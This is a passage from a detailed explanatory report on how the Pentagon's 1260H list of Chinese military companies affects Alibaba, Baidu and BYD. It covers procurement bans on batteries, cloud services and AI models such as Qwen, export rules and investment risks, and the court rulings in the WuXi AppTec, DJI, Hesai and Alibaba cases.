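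Congress addressed embedded batteries more explicitly in December 2025. Section 842 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 covers batteries and cells "whether as end items or embedded within warfighting and support systems", according to the text in CustomsMobile's *Prohibition on acquisition of advanced batteries*. It applies to suppliers that are "foreign entities of concern", including BYD and the other companies named in Section 154. The rule starts on 1 January 2028 for new acquisition programs and on 30 January 2031 for existing ones. The added wording suggests that Section 154 may not have covered embedded batteries.

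Whether the American truck can use BYD cells therefore depends on what kind of truck it is. If the army develops a new military truck, Section 842 very probably rules out BYD cells from 2028. An exception covers batteries with only a small share of materials from companies of concern, but a battery built on BYD cells would be unlikely to qualify. If the base buys a pickup from a local dealer, it may not be buying a "support system" or running an "acquisition program", so the rule might not apply.

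BYD would face these battery limits even if it were not on the 1260H list, because Congress named the company in Section 154 two and a half years before the Pentagon listed it. The limits apply only to the Pentagon. Bloomberg Law noted in January 2024 that the ban did not extend to companies' own commercial purchases, and that Tesla was buying some of its battery cells from BYD.

### An example: Alibaba Cloud and Qwen

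If an American software company that tracks spare parts for the navy uses Alibaba's products, its legal position depends on whether it uses them for its navy contract and whether it rents a service from Alibaba or runs a copy of Qwen on its own machines. The AI provision in the table is Section 1532 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026.

| Use | Section 805 | AI provision |
|---|---|---|
| The navy rents servers from Alibaba Cloud itself | Illegal since 30 June 2026 | Does not cover ordinary servers |
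| The contractor runs the navy's parts service on Alibaba Cloud | Probably illegal from 30 June 2027 | Does not cover ordinary servers |
| The contractor uses a downloaded Qwen model in its navy work | Unclear from 30 June 2027 | Legal unless the Pentagon has issued guidance against it |
| The contractor uses Alibaba Cloud or Qwen only for its other customers | Legal | Legal |

If the contractor runs the parts service on Alibaba Cloud, the navy is buying something that includes a service from a listed company. The exception for components probably doesn't apply, because the definition of a component describes an "item" inside a finished product, which fits a battery much better than rented computing power. The Pentagon's security requirements for cloud services would probably rule out this arrangement anyway.

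A Qwen model that a contractor has downloaded is harder to classify. The contractor has no contract with Alibaba and pays it nothing, so the entity ban has no effect. The product ban covers things that a listed company has "developed", which describes Qwen. But if the contractor delivers a program to the navy with Qwen inside, the model could count as a component, and the exception might apply.

Several summaries describe the AI provision as a ban on models from listed companies. Kobes and colleagues write that contractors have been barred from using such models for Pentagon work since 17 January 2026, and that the listing of Alibaba and Baidu makes the rule much more burdensome. But the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the ban as covering systems from China and other "covered nations".

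The law itself, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, bans only AI from DeepSeek, its hedge fund backer High Flyer, and businesses that High Flyer owns or supports, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws. For other Chinese developers, the Secretary of Defense had 30 days to "consider issuing" guidance against models that pose a risk to national security. Contractors have to stop using a model such as Qwen or Ernie for Pentagon work only if the secretary has issued such guidance, and Kobes and colleagues don't cite any.

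The June listing also gave the Pentagon no new power over these models. The secretary could already issue guidance against AI from any company based in China, including Alibaba and Baidu. The listing may make guidance more likely, since it would be odd for the Pentagon to call Alibaba a Chinese military company and still let contractors use Qwen for military work.

The law does not specify how to treat a model that an American company has built by modifying Qwen. Such models are common. A contractor may not know which model its software supplier started from, and would have to ask to be safe.

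### Other federal limits

In the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, Congress tied several smaller restrictions to the list. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) describes a ban on grants to listed companies and a ban on purchases from them by US intelligence agencies. The BIOSECURE Act, part of the same law, restricts federal money for biotechnology and doesn't concern these three companies.

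The Pentagon must also phase out computers and printers made by listed companies and their subsidiaries. These companies may supply up to 90% of its machines in the first year, 75% in 2027, 50% in 2028 and none in 2029, according to Kobes and colleagues. The rule could affect BYD, whose electronics business assembles devices for other brands. If the Pentagon treats the assembler as the manufacturer, an American brand might have to move some production away from BYD to keep selling to the Pentagon.

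The House of Representatives has passed the *Decoupling from Foreign Adversarial Battery Dependence Act*, though that vote alone does not make it law. Starting in October 2027, the bill would bar the Department of Homeland Security from buying batteries made by BYD and five other named companies. It would also cover any company that the Secretary of Defense has identified as a Chinese military company, according to the text on Congress.wiki. Because the bill names BYD, it would affect the company even without the 1260H listing.

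The Department of Energy (2024) uses a different test. When deciding which applicants get priority for battery manufacturing and recycling grants, it considers whether a "foreign entity of concern" is involved. Crowell & Moring describes such entities as companies located in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or subject to their control. BYD is based in Shenzhen, so it would fit that description even if the Pentagon removed it from the list.

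The Treasury has also proposed using the list to decide which foreign investors can get faster reviews of their deals. Frequent investors would submit information about themselves in advance to the US committee that reviews foreign investments. Cleary Gottlieb explains that an investor could not join the program if a listed company owned more than 10% of it or could appoint one of its directors. Nor could it join if it used a listed company's equipment or infrastructure in what it sells to others. A Singaporean company that hosts its customers' data on Alibaba Cloud might therefore be excluded, even if it has no Pentagon contracts. This restriction would apply much more widely than either ban in Section 805, but excluded investors would lose only the chance of a faster review.

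State governments can also write the list into their own purchasing rules. Tang reported that the House committee on China called the June update a warning to "all levels of government".

### Exports to the three companies

American companies may still export to Alibaba, Baidu and BYD under the usual rules, but they have to check more carefully. US export rules require a license to send certain goods, software and technology to a "military end user" in China. In December 2020 the Commerce Department wrote that being on the Pentagon's older Section 1237 list was a "red flag" that a company might be a military end user. Morrison Foerster and Kobes and colleagues advise exporters to treat the 1260H list the same way.

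The legal tests differ, however. Military end users include the armed forces, the national police, intelligence organizations and anyone whose activities are meant to support military uses. An "indirect affiliation with SASAC" wouldn't meet that test. Evidence that Alibaba had provided AI services to the PLA, as White House officials claimed in a November 2025 memo, would come much closer.

An exporter has to judge for itself whether a customer is a military end user, because the Commerce Department's published list is incomplete. The department could add one of the three companies to that list, and Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies* describes a 1260H listing as a sign of increased risk. Being added would matter more to Alibaba or Baidu than losing the Pentagon as a customer, because their cloud and AI businesses depend on computer hardware and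 software.

The checks can also apply when the Chinese company is the supplier. Kobes and colleagues warn that an American carmaker is exporting technology if it sends BYD technical drawings for a custom battery it wants to buy.

### The NS-CMIC list

A listing on the Treasury's NS-CMIC list could hurt shareholders most. That list's trading ban covers a company's shares and any securities that are based on them or designed to give investors exposure to them, such as depositary receipts and some funds.

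Section 8531 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 requires the president to report on whether any company on the 1260H list qualifies for the Treasury's NS-CMIC list. WilmerHale says the report is due within two years, while Cleary Gottlieb says one is due every two years. On either reading, the first should be due by December 2027. A finding that a company qualifies would not by itself add it to the NS-CMIC list.

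The Treasury would also need stronger grounds than the Pentagon has published. Under the presidential order behind the NS-CMIC list, a company qualifies if it operates in China's defense or surveillance technology sector, or has an ownership or control link to a company that does. A loose affiliation with an industry ministry is not enough. The government could argue that Alibaba's cloud business or Baidu's AI work belongs to one of these sectors, but it would have to make that case separately.

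If it did, holders of Alibaba and Baidu shares would be affected most, because those shares trade on major American exchanges. BYD trades mainly in Hong Kong and Shenzhen, but Americans can own it through depositary receipts and would face the same prohibition. Kobes and colleagues point out that American investors could keep shares they already owned but could not sell them without government permission. They might be stuck with the shares unless the Treasury allowed a period for selling. Investors elsewhere could still trade, but the price would probably fall without American buyers.

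In November 2020 President Trump banned Americans from investing in companies on the Pentagon's older list, and in January 2021 the New York Stock Exchange removed three Chinese phone companies as a result. Later that year President Joe Biden tied the ban to the separate Treasury list instead, which is why Americans could still trade Alibaba's shares after the June announcement.

Removing a company from an American exchange is a milder step than an NS-CMIC listing. Tang reported that after the June update, the House committee on China called for the removal of companies on the Pentagon's list that trade in the United States. American owners of Alibaba or Baidu could then exchange their US-traded certificates for Hong Kong shares and sell those. An NS-CMIC listing would prevent that too, since it applies to Americans wherever they trade.

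### What stays legal

Mondaq's *US Department of War Expands Section 1260H List* explains that Americans may still deal with companies on the 1260H list because it is not a sanctions list. A shop in Ohio can order goods through Alibaba's websites. An American company with no Pentagon contracts can rent Alibaba's servers, build a product on Qwen or work with Baidu on driverless taxis. Anyone can buy or sell the three companies' shares.

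Other rules may still limit a listed company's business in the United States. For example, high tariffs and separate Commerce Department restrictions on Chinese technology in cars have kept BYD's passenger cars out of the American market, and would do so even if BYD were not on the list.

Defense contractors are also free to deal with listed companies in their civilian business, but they may not want to. A contractor that supplies the Pentagon with goods or services covered by the ban risks liability under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. Kobes and colleagues advise contractors to trace their suppliers through several levels and require them to certify that they don't provide products from listed companies. Many contractors may find it cheaper to drop a listed supplier than to prove that its products are never used in a Pentagon contract.

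### Effects so far

Investors barely reacted in June. On 9 June, the first trading day in Hong Kong after the announcement, Alibaba's shares fell 1.43%, while Baidu's rose 0.52% and BYD's 0.40%, according to Liu. The article describes the newly listed companies as falling "across the board", but Baidu and BYD rose. The market was weak that day, so Alibaba's fall may have had other causes. All three had slipped slightly in New York the day before. Baidu's shares had fallen much further in January 2024, after the report about its chatbot.

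Besides the early warning in February, a focus on revenue could also explain why investors reacted so little. Cleary Gottlieb expected the entity ban to have little immediate effect because of the kinds of companies on the list, and the Pentagon was never likely to be a large customer of a Chinese search engine or shopping site. The calm market in June shows only that investors did not think the NS-CMIC risk had grown much that day, not that the risk is small. Share prices since then are a poor measure of the list's effects because earnings, AI news and US-China trade talks have also moved them.

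There is little evidence of lost business. The lobbying ban gives Washington lobbyists a strong reason to drop listed clients, but commercial partners face no such rule unless they sell to the Pentagon. eWeek's *Pentagon Blacklist Hits China AI Giants Alibaba, Baidu, and Unitree* describes the companies as gaining momentum abroad before the announcement. Baidu was planning to offer driverless taxis in Europe with the American ride-hailing company Lyft. The list does not prohibit that partnership, though Lyft would have to consider how it looks to American politicians and customers.

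The effect on Qwen, Alibaba's family of AI models, is even harder to measure. American companies that were already using the models can continue without telling anyone. A company that switches to another model may be reacting to the list, or it may have found a better model, since new ones come out often. Because downloads are free, Alibaba would lose influence among developers and possible cloud customers if American users left, rather than immediate sales.

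The effects on defense contractors should be easier to see after 30 June 2027. Until then, contractors can resell BYD's products to the Pentagon or run a Pentagon service on Alibaba Cloud without breaking Section 805, so they have little legal reason to report that they have stopped doing either.

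## How have courts judged the Pentagon's evidence against other firms?

In August 2026 the Pentagon lost two court cases about the 1260H list and part of a third. A district judge in Washington blocked the listing of the drug-services company WuXi AppTec because the Pentagon had misread its own sources. The federal appeals court there then faulted the Pentagon for not explaining a finding about the drone maker DJI and for giving the sensor maker Hesai no chance to respond. Of the three companies, only WuXi AppTec has come off the list.

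| Company | Listing under review | Ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WuXi AppTec | June 2026 | District court, 7 August: preliminary injunction | Removed from the list in November |
| DJI | January 2025 | Appeals court, 14 August: partly for each side | Still listed; the district court must look again at one finding |
| Hesai | October 2024 | Appeals court, 18 August: for Hesai | Still listed; the Pentagon must give it a fair process |

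### What a judge reviews

Companies challenging their listing in court usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how US federal agencies make decisions. It lets courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

The judge reviews the administrative record and the reasons the Pentagon gave when it listed the company. Neither the Pentagon's lawyers nor the judge can justify the listing with reasons added later. Lawyers call this the Chenery principle, after a 1940s Supreme Court case. Because the judge relies on the record, the company normally can't win by bringing new evidence to court.

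The Pentagon needs "substantial evidence" for its findings, which means only evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate, even if the judge would have reached a different conclusion. Judges are even more lenient on national security and foreign affairs. James Boasberg, who heard WuXi AppTec's case as chief judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, quoted a precedent under which such review is "extremely deferential".

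The Pentagon also needs only one valid ground to list a company, so a company challenging its listing has to defeat every ground given. Its best chance is usually to show that the Pentagon got its facts wrong or left out a necessary step in its reasoning. A judge is unlikely to consider an argument that the company's ties to the Chinese state are harmless, because courts leave that kind of judgment to the Pentagon.

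A company can also argue that the Pentagon violated the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution by listing it without a fair process. That argument is about procedure, so a company can win even if the evidence against it is strong.

### Xiaomi and Luokung in 2021

In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi and the mapping company Luokung each persuaded a judge in Washington to block their designation as "Communist Chinese military companies" under the older law, Section 1237. In Xiaomi's case, the Pentagon had relied on the company's investments in 5G and AI and on an award to its founder. The judge interpreted the law's phrase "affiliated with" to mean common ownership or effective control, and found that the evidence showed neither.

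Later that year the Pentagon dropped the old label for every company that still had it, as it announced in its *Notice of the Removal of the Designation as Communist Chinese Military Companies*. By then Congress had created the 1260H list.

The two cases are only of limited help to companies on the current list. Congress has since adopted a looser definition of affiliation, so Alibaba can't rely on the stricter definition that helped Xiaomi. But Boasberg cited the Xiaomi ruling in 2026 to show that judges still check the Pentagon's work in national security cases, and he borrowed a line from it about careless errors.

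### WuXi AppTec's listing

The Pentagon listed WuXi AppTec on the same day as Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, so its case is a good guide to how a judge might treat the evidence behind other June listings. The company earned about 70% of its 2025 revenue from American customers, employs roughly 450 people at six US sites and is building a $600 million plant in Delaware.

The company had spent almost two years trying to stay off the list. In August 2024 it briefed Pentagon officials and then answered their questions in writing, and the Pentagon left it off the January 2025 list. After Congress widened the legal definition, the company asked for another meeting, held in November 2025. The company did not know that Deputy Secretary Feinberg had told Congress in October that it qualified for the list.

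On 8 June 2026 WuXi AppTec wrote to Feinberg to dispute the three claims about it in the withdrawn February list. Hours later the Pentagon republished them word for word, saying that SASAC indirectly owned the company and that the company was indirectly affiliated with SASTIND, the arms-industry regulator, and with the PLA.

WuXi AppTec (2026) argued in its 11 June complaint that the listing was arbitrary and unsupported by substantial evidence, and that the Pentagon had harmed its constitutional rights without adequate notice. The company also called the designation "the product of political pressure", according to CNA's *US judge blocks Pentagon from listing WuXi as Chinese military-linked firm* (2026). Boasberg ruled only on whether the listing was arbitrary and capricious, because that was enough to decide the company's request for a preliminary injunction.

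### The 5.32% that AVIC did not own

The Pentagon's main ground was indirect ownership by SASAC, based on the 5.32% stake that the state-owned aircraft maker AVIC supposedly held through the AVIC Military-Civilian Integration Selected Fund.

The figure came from a 2019 web post about the fund's largest holdings. It meant that the fund had put 5.32% of its money into WuXi AppTec shares. The Pentagon took it to mean that the fund owned 5.32% of the company, which Boasberg called "flat-out wrong". The Pentagon also cited a 2024 article as evidence of a further, undisclosed investment, but the article described the same 2019 holding.

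The company calculated that a 5.32% stake would have been worth about $850 million in 2019, more than 40 times the fund's total assets. It put the fund's actual holding at about $200,000 worth of shares bought on the open market, or roughly 0.001% of the company. Boasberg did not adopt these numbers, because they came from outside the administrative record, but he concluded without them that the Pentagon had confused two different percentages.

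Boasberg left open whether such a tiny holding could count as indirect ownership. Earlier in DJI's case, another judge of the same court had read the law to require some control over a company rather than just holding its shares. The Pentagon had never considered whether a much smaller stake would be enough, and Boasberg could not decide that for it.

### The laboratory work

The Pentagon based its other two grounds on a single document, a list of approvals that China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued in October 2022. The approvals allowed drug studies to use human genetic material. For each study, the ministry listed the applicant, the hospital, the contract research organization and any outside laboratories.

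The Pentagon wrote that WuXi AppTec had conducted five studies, or sets of studies, "in partnership with SASTIND-supervised universities": Peking, Xiamen, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Jilin and Sichuan. It also said that a WuXi AppTec subsidiary had received the ministry's approval. Neither claim matched the document, in which the applicants were mostly international drug companies and the hospitals were the ones linked to the universities. The document listed WuXi AppTec and its subsidiaries only as third-party laboratories.

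WuXi AppTec's chief executive explained that in such studies, a drug company chooses a hospital to run the study and a laboratory to process the samples, and signs a separate contract with each. The laboratory works for the drug company and has no joint project with the hospital. Boasberg treated this explanation as an illustration because it was also outside the record, but it shows why the Pentagon couldn't infer a partnership from two names in the same row.

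The University of Michigan also appeared in the document. It was the applicant for one of the studies, at a Peking University hospital, which is a more direct role than WuXi AppTec's. Boasberg wrote that if an outside laboratory's role were enough to prove a close association with SASTIND, the University of Michigan would also be a Chinese military company.

The PLA claim had the same weakness. It rested on one study at the PLA General Hospital. The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk was the study's applicant, and a WuXi AppTec subsidiary in Shanghai was one of three outside laboratories. The Pentagon pointed out that nothing showed the study had ended, but Boasberg replied that even continuing laboratory work would not make the company a partner in it.

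Boasberg left open whether laboratory work can amount to an affiliation. Processing samples for a military hospital might be relevant, depending on what the laboratory and the hospital did together. The Pentagon would have to describe that relationship correctly and explain why it was close. In this case it had done neither, so WuXi AppTec was likely to defeat all three grounds.

### How the company showed harm

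To get a preliminary injunction, a company must also show that it is likely to suffer harm that a later victory can't repair. Financial losses often don't qualify, because the loser of a lawsuit can pay compensation. But the US government's legal immunity usually protects it from paying damages for a decision like this one, so WuXi AppTec would be unable to recover the value of any business it lost.

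WuXi AppTec had specific examples of how its listing affected its business. Within weeks, one American drug company paused all dealings with it and another put every joint project on hold. Two customers ended or moved programs, saying they needed to protect government funding. A supplier suspended shipments, and an online marketplace for research services stopped customers from buying WuXi AppTec's services without a special exception.

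The BIOSECURE Act of December 2025 gave customers good reason to act quickly. It requires the White House budget office to name "biotechnology companies of concern". Once the restrictions apply, federal agencies may not buy from those companies or hire contractors that use their services for federal work. Recipients of federal grants and loans face similar limits. A biotechnology company can be named for appearing on the 1260H list, so a drug company with government contracts might eventually have to stop using WuXi AppTec.

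The government called the harm speculative because the budget office had not yet named anyone. Boasberg disagreed because customers were already leaving. The government then argued that losses in the millions were small for a company with $6.7 billion in annual revenue. He rejected this too, because the documented losses covered only the first weeks and were still growing.

The government's third argument was that customers would return if WuXi AppTec won its case. That is less likely in drug development than in most industries. A customer that changes manufacturers may have to retest its production process and make new submissions to the US drug regulator, so it has little reason to change back.

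Later figures suggest that the company was in no immediate financial danger. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 45.54 billion yuan, up 38.6% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026), which links to a report on the results. This doesn't contradict the evidence in court, because drug programs last for years and a lost contract may not affect revenue for some time. But the injunction shows that a company needn't be close to collapse to get one.

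Alibaba, Baidu and BYD would need different evidence of harm. The BIOSECURE Act doesn't apply to them, and a company can usually replace a cloud service or a bus supplier more easily than a drug manufacturer.

Boasberg accepted that the government has a serious interest in protecting military supply chains, but thought the public also had an interest in an accurate list. He refused to suspend the injunction during an appeal and set WuXi AppTec's security deposit at one dollar. The Pentagon had not relied on any classified intelligence, which helped the company. A judge who knows there is secret evidence may be much more reluctant to block a listing.

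### The removal in November

The Pentagon took WuXi AppTec off the list three months after the ruling. The removal notice became public on 9 November, and the Federal Register published it the next day. According to Zhang, the Pentagon said it was complying with the injunction and that its decision was "without prejudice to relisting the entity". WuXi AppTec also attributed its removal to the court order, in a statement quoted in Yicai Global's *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From ‘Chinese Military Company’ List* (2026).

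The removal was therefore not an admission that WuXi AppTec has no military ties. Boasberg had said that the Pentagon could list the company again if it described the evidence accurately and explained why it met the legal definition. The Pentagon declined in August to say whether it would appeal, according to *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026) on Bureaucracy Times, a blog about federal agencies. The November reports of the removal do not mention an appeal.

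WuXi AppTec's shares still rose about 6% in Hong Kong on 10 November on the news, and Citigroup analysts said the company could now work on US federally funded projects, according to Zhang.

The budget office's first list of biotechnology companies of concern is due by 18 December 2026. Boasberg described a 1260H listing as necessary for inclusion, which would rule out WuXi AppTec for now. The law firm Greenberg Traurig disagrees, advising clients in its *BIOSECURE Act Update* that the injunction doesn't affect other ways the government could name the company. Boasberg was discussing the part of the law that refers to the 1260H list, so his description may not cover the whole law.

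### DJI's partial victory

DJI had less success challenging the Pentagon's evidence. It lost completely in the district court in September 2025, and White & Case's *Court upholds Department of Defense designation of DJI* presented the decision as a warning to companies facing similar designations. On appeal, a three-judge panel accepted only one of DJI's four arguments.

The first was that the Pentagon should have warned DJI before listing it. The Constitution doesn't protect a company against damage to its reputation alone. Under a doctrine called "stigma-plus", the company must also show that the government formally excluded it from something, such as government contracts, or that the damage was so severe that it could hardly continue in its line of business.

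DJI's lawyers argued only that the damage was severe. They said two important customers had stopped buying from DJI and several states had banned their agencies from using its drones. Judge Garcia, who wrote the ruling, was not convinced, because DJI itself said it was still the market leader after years on the list. He contrasted DJI with a dairy company in an older case that had sold almost all its products to the government and had effectively gone out of business when officials questioned its integrity.

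The second argument was about DJI's "National Enterprise Technology Center" award, which the Pentagon had treated as help from China's military planners. DJI said the news article behind this conclusion showed only that the company was eligible for tax breaks and subsidies.

Garcia found the Pentagon's conclusion reasonable. According to the article, companies with the award "enjoy" its benefits, including a lower tax rate on imported equipment, which a company would be expected to use. The article also described DJI's success in getting other government subsidies. DJI's denial didn't help because it appeared only in its lawyers' brief, which isn't evidence.

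This part of the ruling shows that the Pentagon may need little evidence. A single article was enough because the Pentagon had reported it accurately and drawn a plausible conclusion. In WuXi AppTec's case, the Pentagon had cited several sources, but they did not support what it wrote.

DJI's third argument was that the Pentagon had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan or Nokia Bell, which DJI said had the same award and made products with military uses. Garcia wrote that an agency must explain itself if it decides similar cases differently, but that the Pentagon had made no decision about these three companies. The Pentagon doesn't have to investigate every comparable company before it lists one. Alibaba or BYD would therefore gain little by naming an unlisted competitor with similar ties, unless the Pentagon had considered that competitor and chosen to leave it out.

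### The blacked-out finding

The argument DJI won concerned the Pentagon's claim that the company "contributes" to China's defense industrial base. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of this claim. The district judge could have read the secret version but upheld the finding without reading it. He relied instead on arguments from the government's lawyers and on facts from other parts of the report.

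That violated the Chenery principle. The Pentagon's real reason might have been unrelated to the facts its lawyers emphasized, and no one could tell without reading the blacked-out pages. The appeals court sent the question back to the district court, which can now read the classified version and decide whether DJI's lawyers may see any of it. One of those lawyers has a top-secret security clearance, his colleague Derek Shaffer told Todd (2026) in *Litigators of the Week*.

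Shaffer argued that the ruling shows the listing can't withstand scrutiny on the public record. That is a fair description of the contribution finding, which has no public explanation. But the Pentagon may still win once a judge has read its secret explanation.

The Pentagon had issued its June 2026 list while the appeal was pending, with new reasons for listing DJI. Garcia decided that the new list did not end the case, at least on the available evidence. Courts don't rule on disputes that no longer matter, but each yearly list may do its own damage to a company's reputation, and the Pentagon might use the same reasoning or procedure again. It was also unclear whether the new reasons were true and enough by themselves to justify the listing.

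Without this part of the ruling, the yearly updates could make a listing very hard to challenge, because the Pentagon could issue a new list each time a court was about to rule on the old one. DJI filed its first complaint in October 2024, and its case took almost two years to get this far. Garcia still left the government free to argue later that the dispute is over.

### Hesai's right to respond

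Four days later, Hesai won its challenge to its second listing, from October 2024, with the constitutional argument that DJI had neglected. The district court had upheld that listing in July 2025 after interpreting the term "military-civil fusion contributor", according to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025). It had also found that any procedural unfairness made no difference because Hesai had not shown any resulting harm.

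A different appeals panel reversed that decision, and Judge Garcia again wrote the opinion. Hesai had pointed to the laws that automatically bar listed companies from some government contracts, grants and loans. The panel found that this exclusion, combined with the damage to Hesai's reputation, was enough for constitutional protection. The government objected that Hesai had not named any contract it wanted, but Garcia answered that losing the right to compete was what counted.

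He relied on a 1971 Supreme Court case in which a police chief had posted notices in a town's liquor stores forbidding them to sell alcohol to a particular woman. She had a right to be heard because the notices both shamed her and stopped her from buying alcohol as other residents could, and no one had asked whether she planned to buy any.

The same contract ban applied to DJI, so DJI might also have won on this point if its lawyers had raised it properly. The two rulings differ because the companies made different arguments, not because the court thought Hesai deserved more protection.

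Under the Hesai ruling, the Pentagon must show a company the unclassified evidence against it and let it reply, at least in writing, before a listing becomes final. The court took these rules from cases about groups that the State Department had designated as terrorist organizations.

The government feared a company with advance warning would hide its ties, for example by moving assets into new firms or concealing its owners. The court said this could justify a delay in a particular case if the Pentagon gave specific reasons. The Pentagon had given none for Hesai, a publicly traded company that was already on the list, so a warning would have given it little new reason to hide its ties.

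Hesai did not have to prove that a reply would have changed the outcome. It did not see the evidence in time to reply, so the court could not assume that a reply would have been useless.

Still, the judges left the listing in place while the Pentagon corrects the procedure, as courts had done in the terrorism cases. They also noted that Hesai was on the June 2026 list anyway. WuXi AppTec gained much more from a district judge's temporary order than Hesai did from a complete victory on appeal.

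The appeals court did not review the evidence against Hesai. According to Foretek (2026), in *Judges Scrutinize DOD's Claim Of Hesai's China Military Ties*, the judges seriously questioned the Pentagon's broad definition of a "contributor" at the hearing in March. Hesai's lawyer James Tysse told Todd that he had warned the judges the definition could cover almost any technology company operating in China, including American ones. The court didn't need to settle the definition once it had decided that the procedure was unfair.

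### What this means for ties to SASAC and MIIT

The courts did not decide in any of the three rulings whether an affiliation with SASAC or MIIT is enough for a listing. The Pentagon claims such affiliations for Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. The WuXi AppTec case involved SASAC, but as an alleged owner. The rulings show what the Pentagon's internal reports on Alibaba, Baidu and BYD would need to contain.

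First, the Pentagon has to get its facts right. Suppose it based its SASAC claim about Alibaba on Qianxun, the satellite-positioning company that Alibaba founded with the arms maker Norinco. If it wrote that Alibaba still owns half of Qianxun, it would repeat the kind of mistake it made with the AVIC fund, because Alibaba's investment vehicle gave up that stake in 2018. A judge would probably defer to the Pentagon if it correctly described the shares that Alibaba-linked executives still hold and explained why the association is close.

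The Pentagon could also have trouble relying on "indirect affiliation", because Boasberg doubted that the law covers it. The statute covers companies that a state body "directly or indirectly" owns or controls, and then mentions affiliation separately. Boasberg thought that, grammatically, "indirectly" most naturally applies only to ownership and control. He didn't have to decide the point, so his comment isn't binding.

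If another judge agreed with him, the SASAC claims against Alibaba and Baidu could fail, because the Pentagon describes both affiliations only as indirect. BYD would have a weaker challenge, because the Pentagon says it is also directly affiliated with SASAC. But Congress defined affiliation to include informal associations, and the government could reasonably argue that two organizations can have a close informal association through a third. A court that accepted this argument might reject the word "indirectly" but still uphold the claim.

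Bureaucracy Times notes that the Pentagon calls Alibaba, Baidu and BYD military-civil fusion contributors because of their MIIT affiliation, a label it did not use for WuXi AppTec. The DJI ruling is relevant because, if the law requires a separate finding that a company contributes to China's defense industry, the Pentagon must have explained that finding in its own report, and its lawyers can't add the explanation in court. Whether the law requires such a finding is still undecided on appeal.

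The Pentagon may also have repeated the mistake it made with Hesai. It issued the June list before the Hesai ruling, and WuXi AppTec, at least, did not see the evidence against it until it sued. If Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were treated the same way, they have a strong constitutional argument, but a court would probably give them a chance to respond rather than immediately order their removal from the list.

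The government could argue that their cases are different. The appeals court left open, in a footnote, what would happen if a company had no interest in the government contracts and grants it had lost, or if these were too remote from its business. BYD should have little difficulty answering this argument, because it makes buses and batteries that agencies might buy. Baidu might have to explain what it would sell to the Pentagon.

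The appeals court's rulings bind only federal courts in Washington. Alibaba sued in San Jose, California, where a different appeals court sets the precedents, so the judge can follow the DJI and Hesai rulings but doesn't have to.

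## What have Alibaba and BYD won in court?

Alibaba has won a court order that stops the Pentagon from enforcing the lobbying ban against it, but the company is still on the 1260H list. BYD has no reported victory. *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026), a Reuters article from late October, reports that two BYD subsidiaries sued over the lobbying ban in September 2026 but mentions no ruling in their case. The article does not name Baidu among the companies that have gone to court.

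The listing and the lobbying ban are separate disputes. If a court took Alibaba off the list, the lobbying ban would also stop applying, because it covers only lobbyists for listed companies. But if a court blocked only the lobbying ban, Alibaba would stay on the list and the bans on Pentagon purchases would still apply.

| Company | Challenge to the listing | Challenge to the lobbying ban |
|---|---|---|
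| Alibaba | Sued in June; undecided in late October | Preliminary injunction on 26 October |
| BYD | No known lawsuit | Two subsidiaries sued in September; no reported ruling |
| Baidu | No known lawsuit | No known lawsuit |

### Alibaba's complaint

Alibaba and its American subsidiary sued in the federal court in San Jose, California, on 23 June. The defendants are the Pentagon, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Deputy Secretary Feinberg and Michael Cadenazzi, the official in charge of industrial base policy. The docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse shows five claims:

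- the Pentagon's decision was arbitrary, exceeded its legal powers and lacked substantial evidence;
- the Pentagon did not follow the procedure that the law requires;
- the decision was contrary to Alibaba's constitutional rights, which is a ground for setting aside any agency decision;
- the government violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech;
- the government violated the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process.

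In its complaint, Alibaba said the Pentagon's findings "have no basis in fact or law" and described itself as an ordinary business with an independent board. It said it builds its products for retail, logistics and business computing, "not weapons, defense, or intelligence", according to Daily Sabah's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation*. Alibaba also said its shareholders are mostly large American institutions such as J.P. Morgan, Citigroup and BlackRock, CBS News' *Alibaba sues Pentagon over blacklist designation* reports.

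The Pentagon didn't claim that the Chinese state owns or controls Alibaba, so the points about the board and the shareholders don't address the claims it did make.

The description of Alibaba's products is more useful. If the court requires proof that the company actually contributes to China's defense industrial base, it will matter whether arms makers use anything Alibaba sells. But a company that builds products for shops and offices can also have military customers.

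Alibaba may do better with its argument that the designation is unconstitutionally vague. The phrase "close formal or informal association" is loose, but courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law, and Congress did at least define the term.

Alibaba's complaint about procedure is probably stronger. The company argued that the Pentagon used no fair process to reach its conclusion, according to Associated Press' *Alibaba sues the U.S. for 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026). If the Pentagon left Alibaba's written submissions unanswered, as the company says, it passed up a chance to hear Alibaba's side. A reply alone might not have been enough under the Hesai ruling, which also entitles a company to see the unclassified evidence.

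Alibaba told the San Jose court about a recent ruling elsewhere on 13 August and about another on 20 August, according to the docket. The entries don't name the rulings, but the dates fit WuXi AppTec's injunction and either Hesai's victory or DJI's partial one.

### Why the listing is still undecided

Alibaba asked for urgent relief only from the lobbying ban, whereas WuXi AppTec asked a judge to block its listing immediately. The docket up to 28 August shows no motion from Alibaba for a ruling on the listing itself.

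Alibaba hasn't publicly explained this choice, but there are two likely reasons. First, when it filed its urgent motion on 30 June, it had not seen the administrative record, which the Pentagon produced a month later, so it could not look there for factual mistakes like the ones that won WuXi AppTec its injunction.

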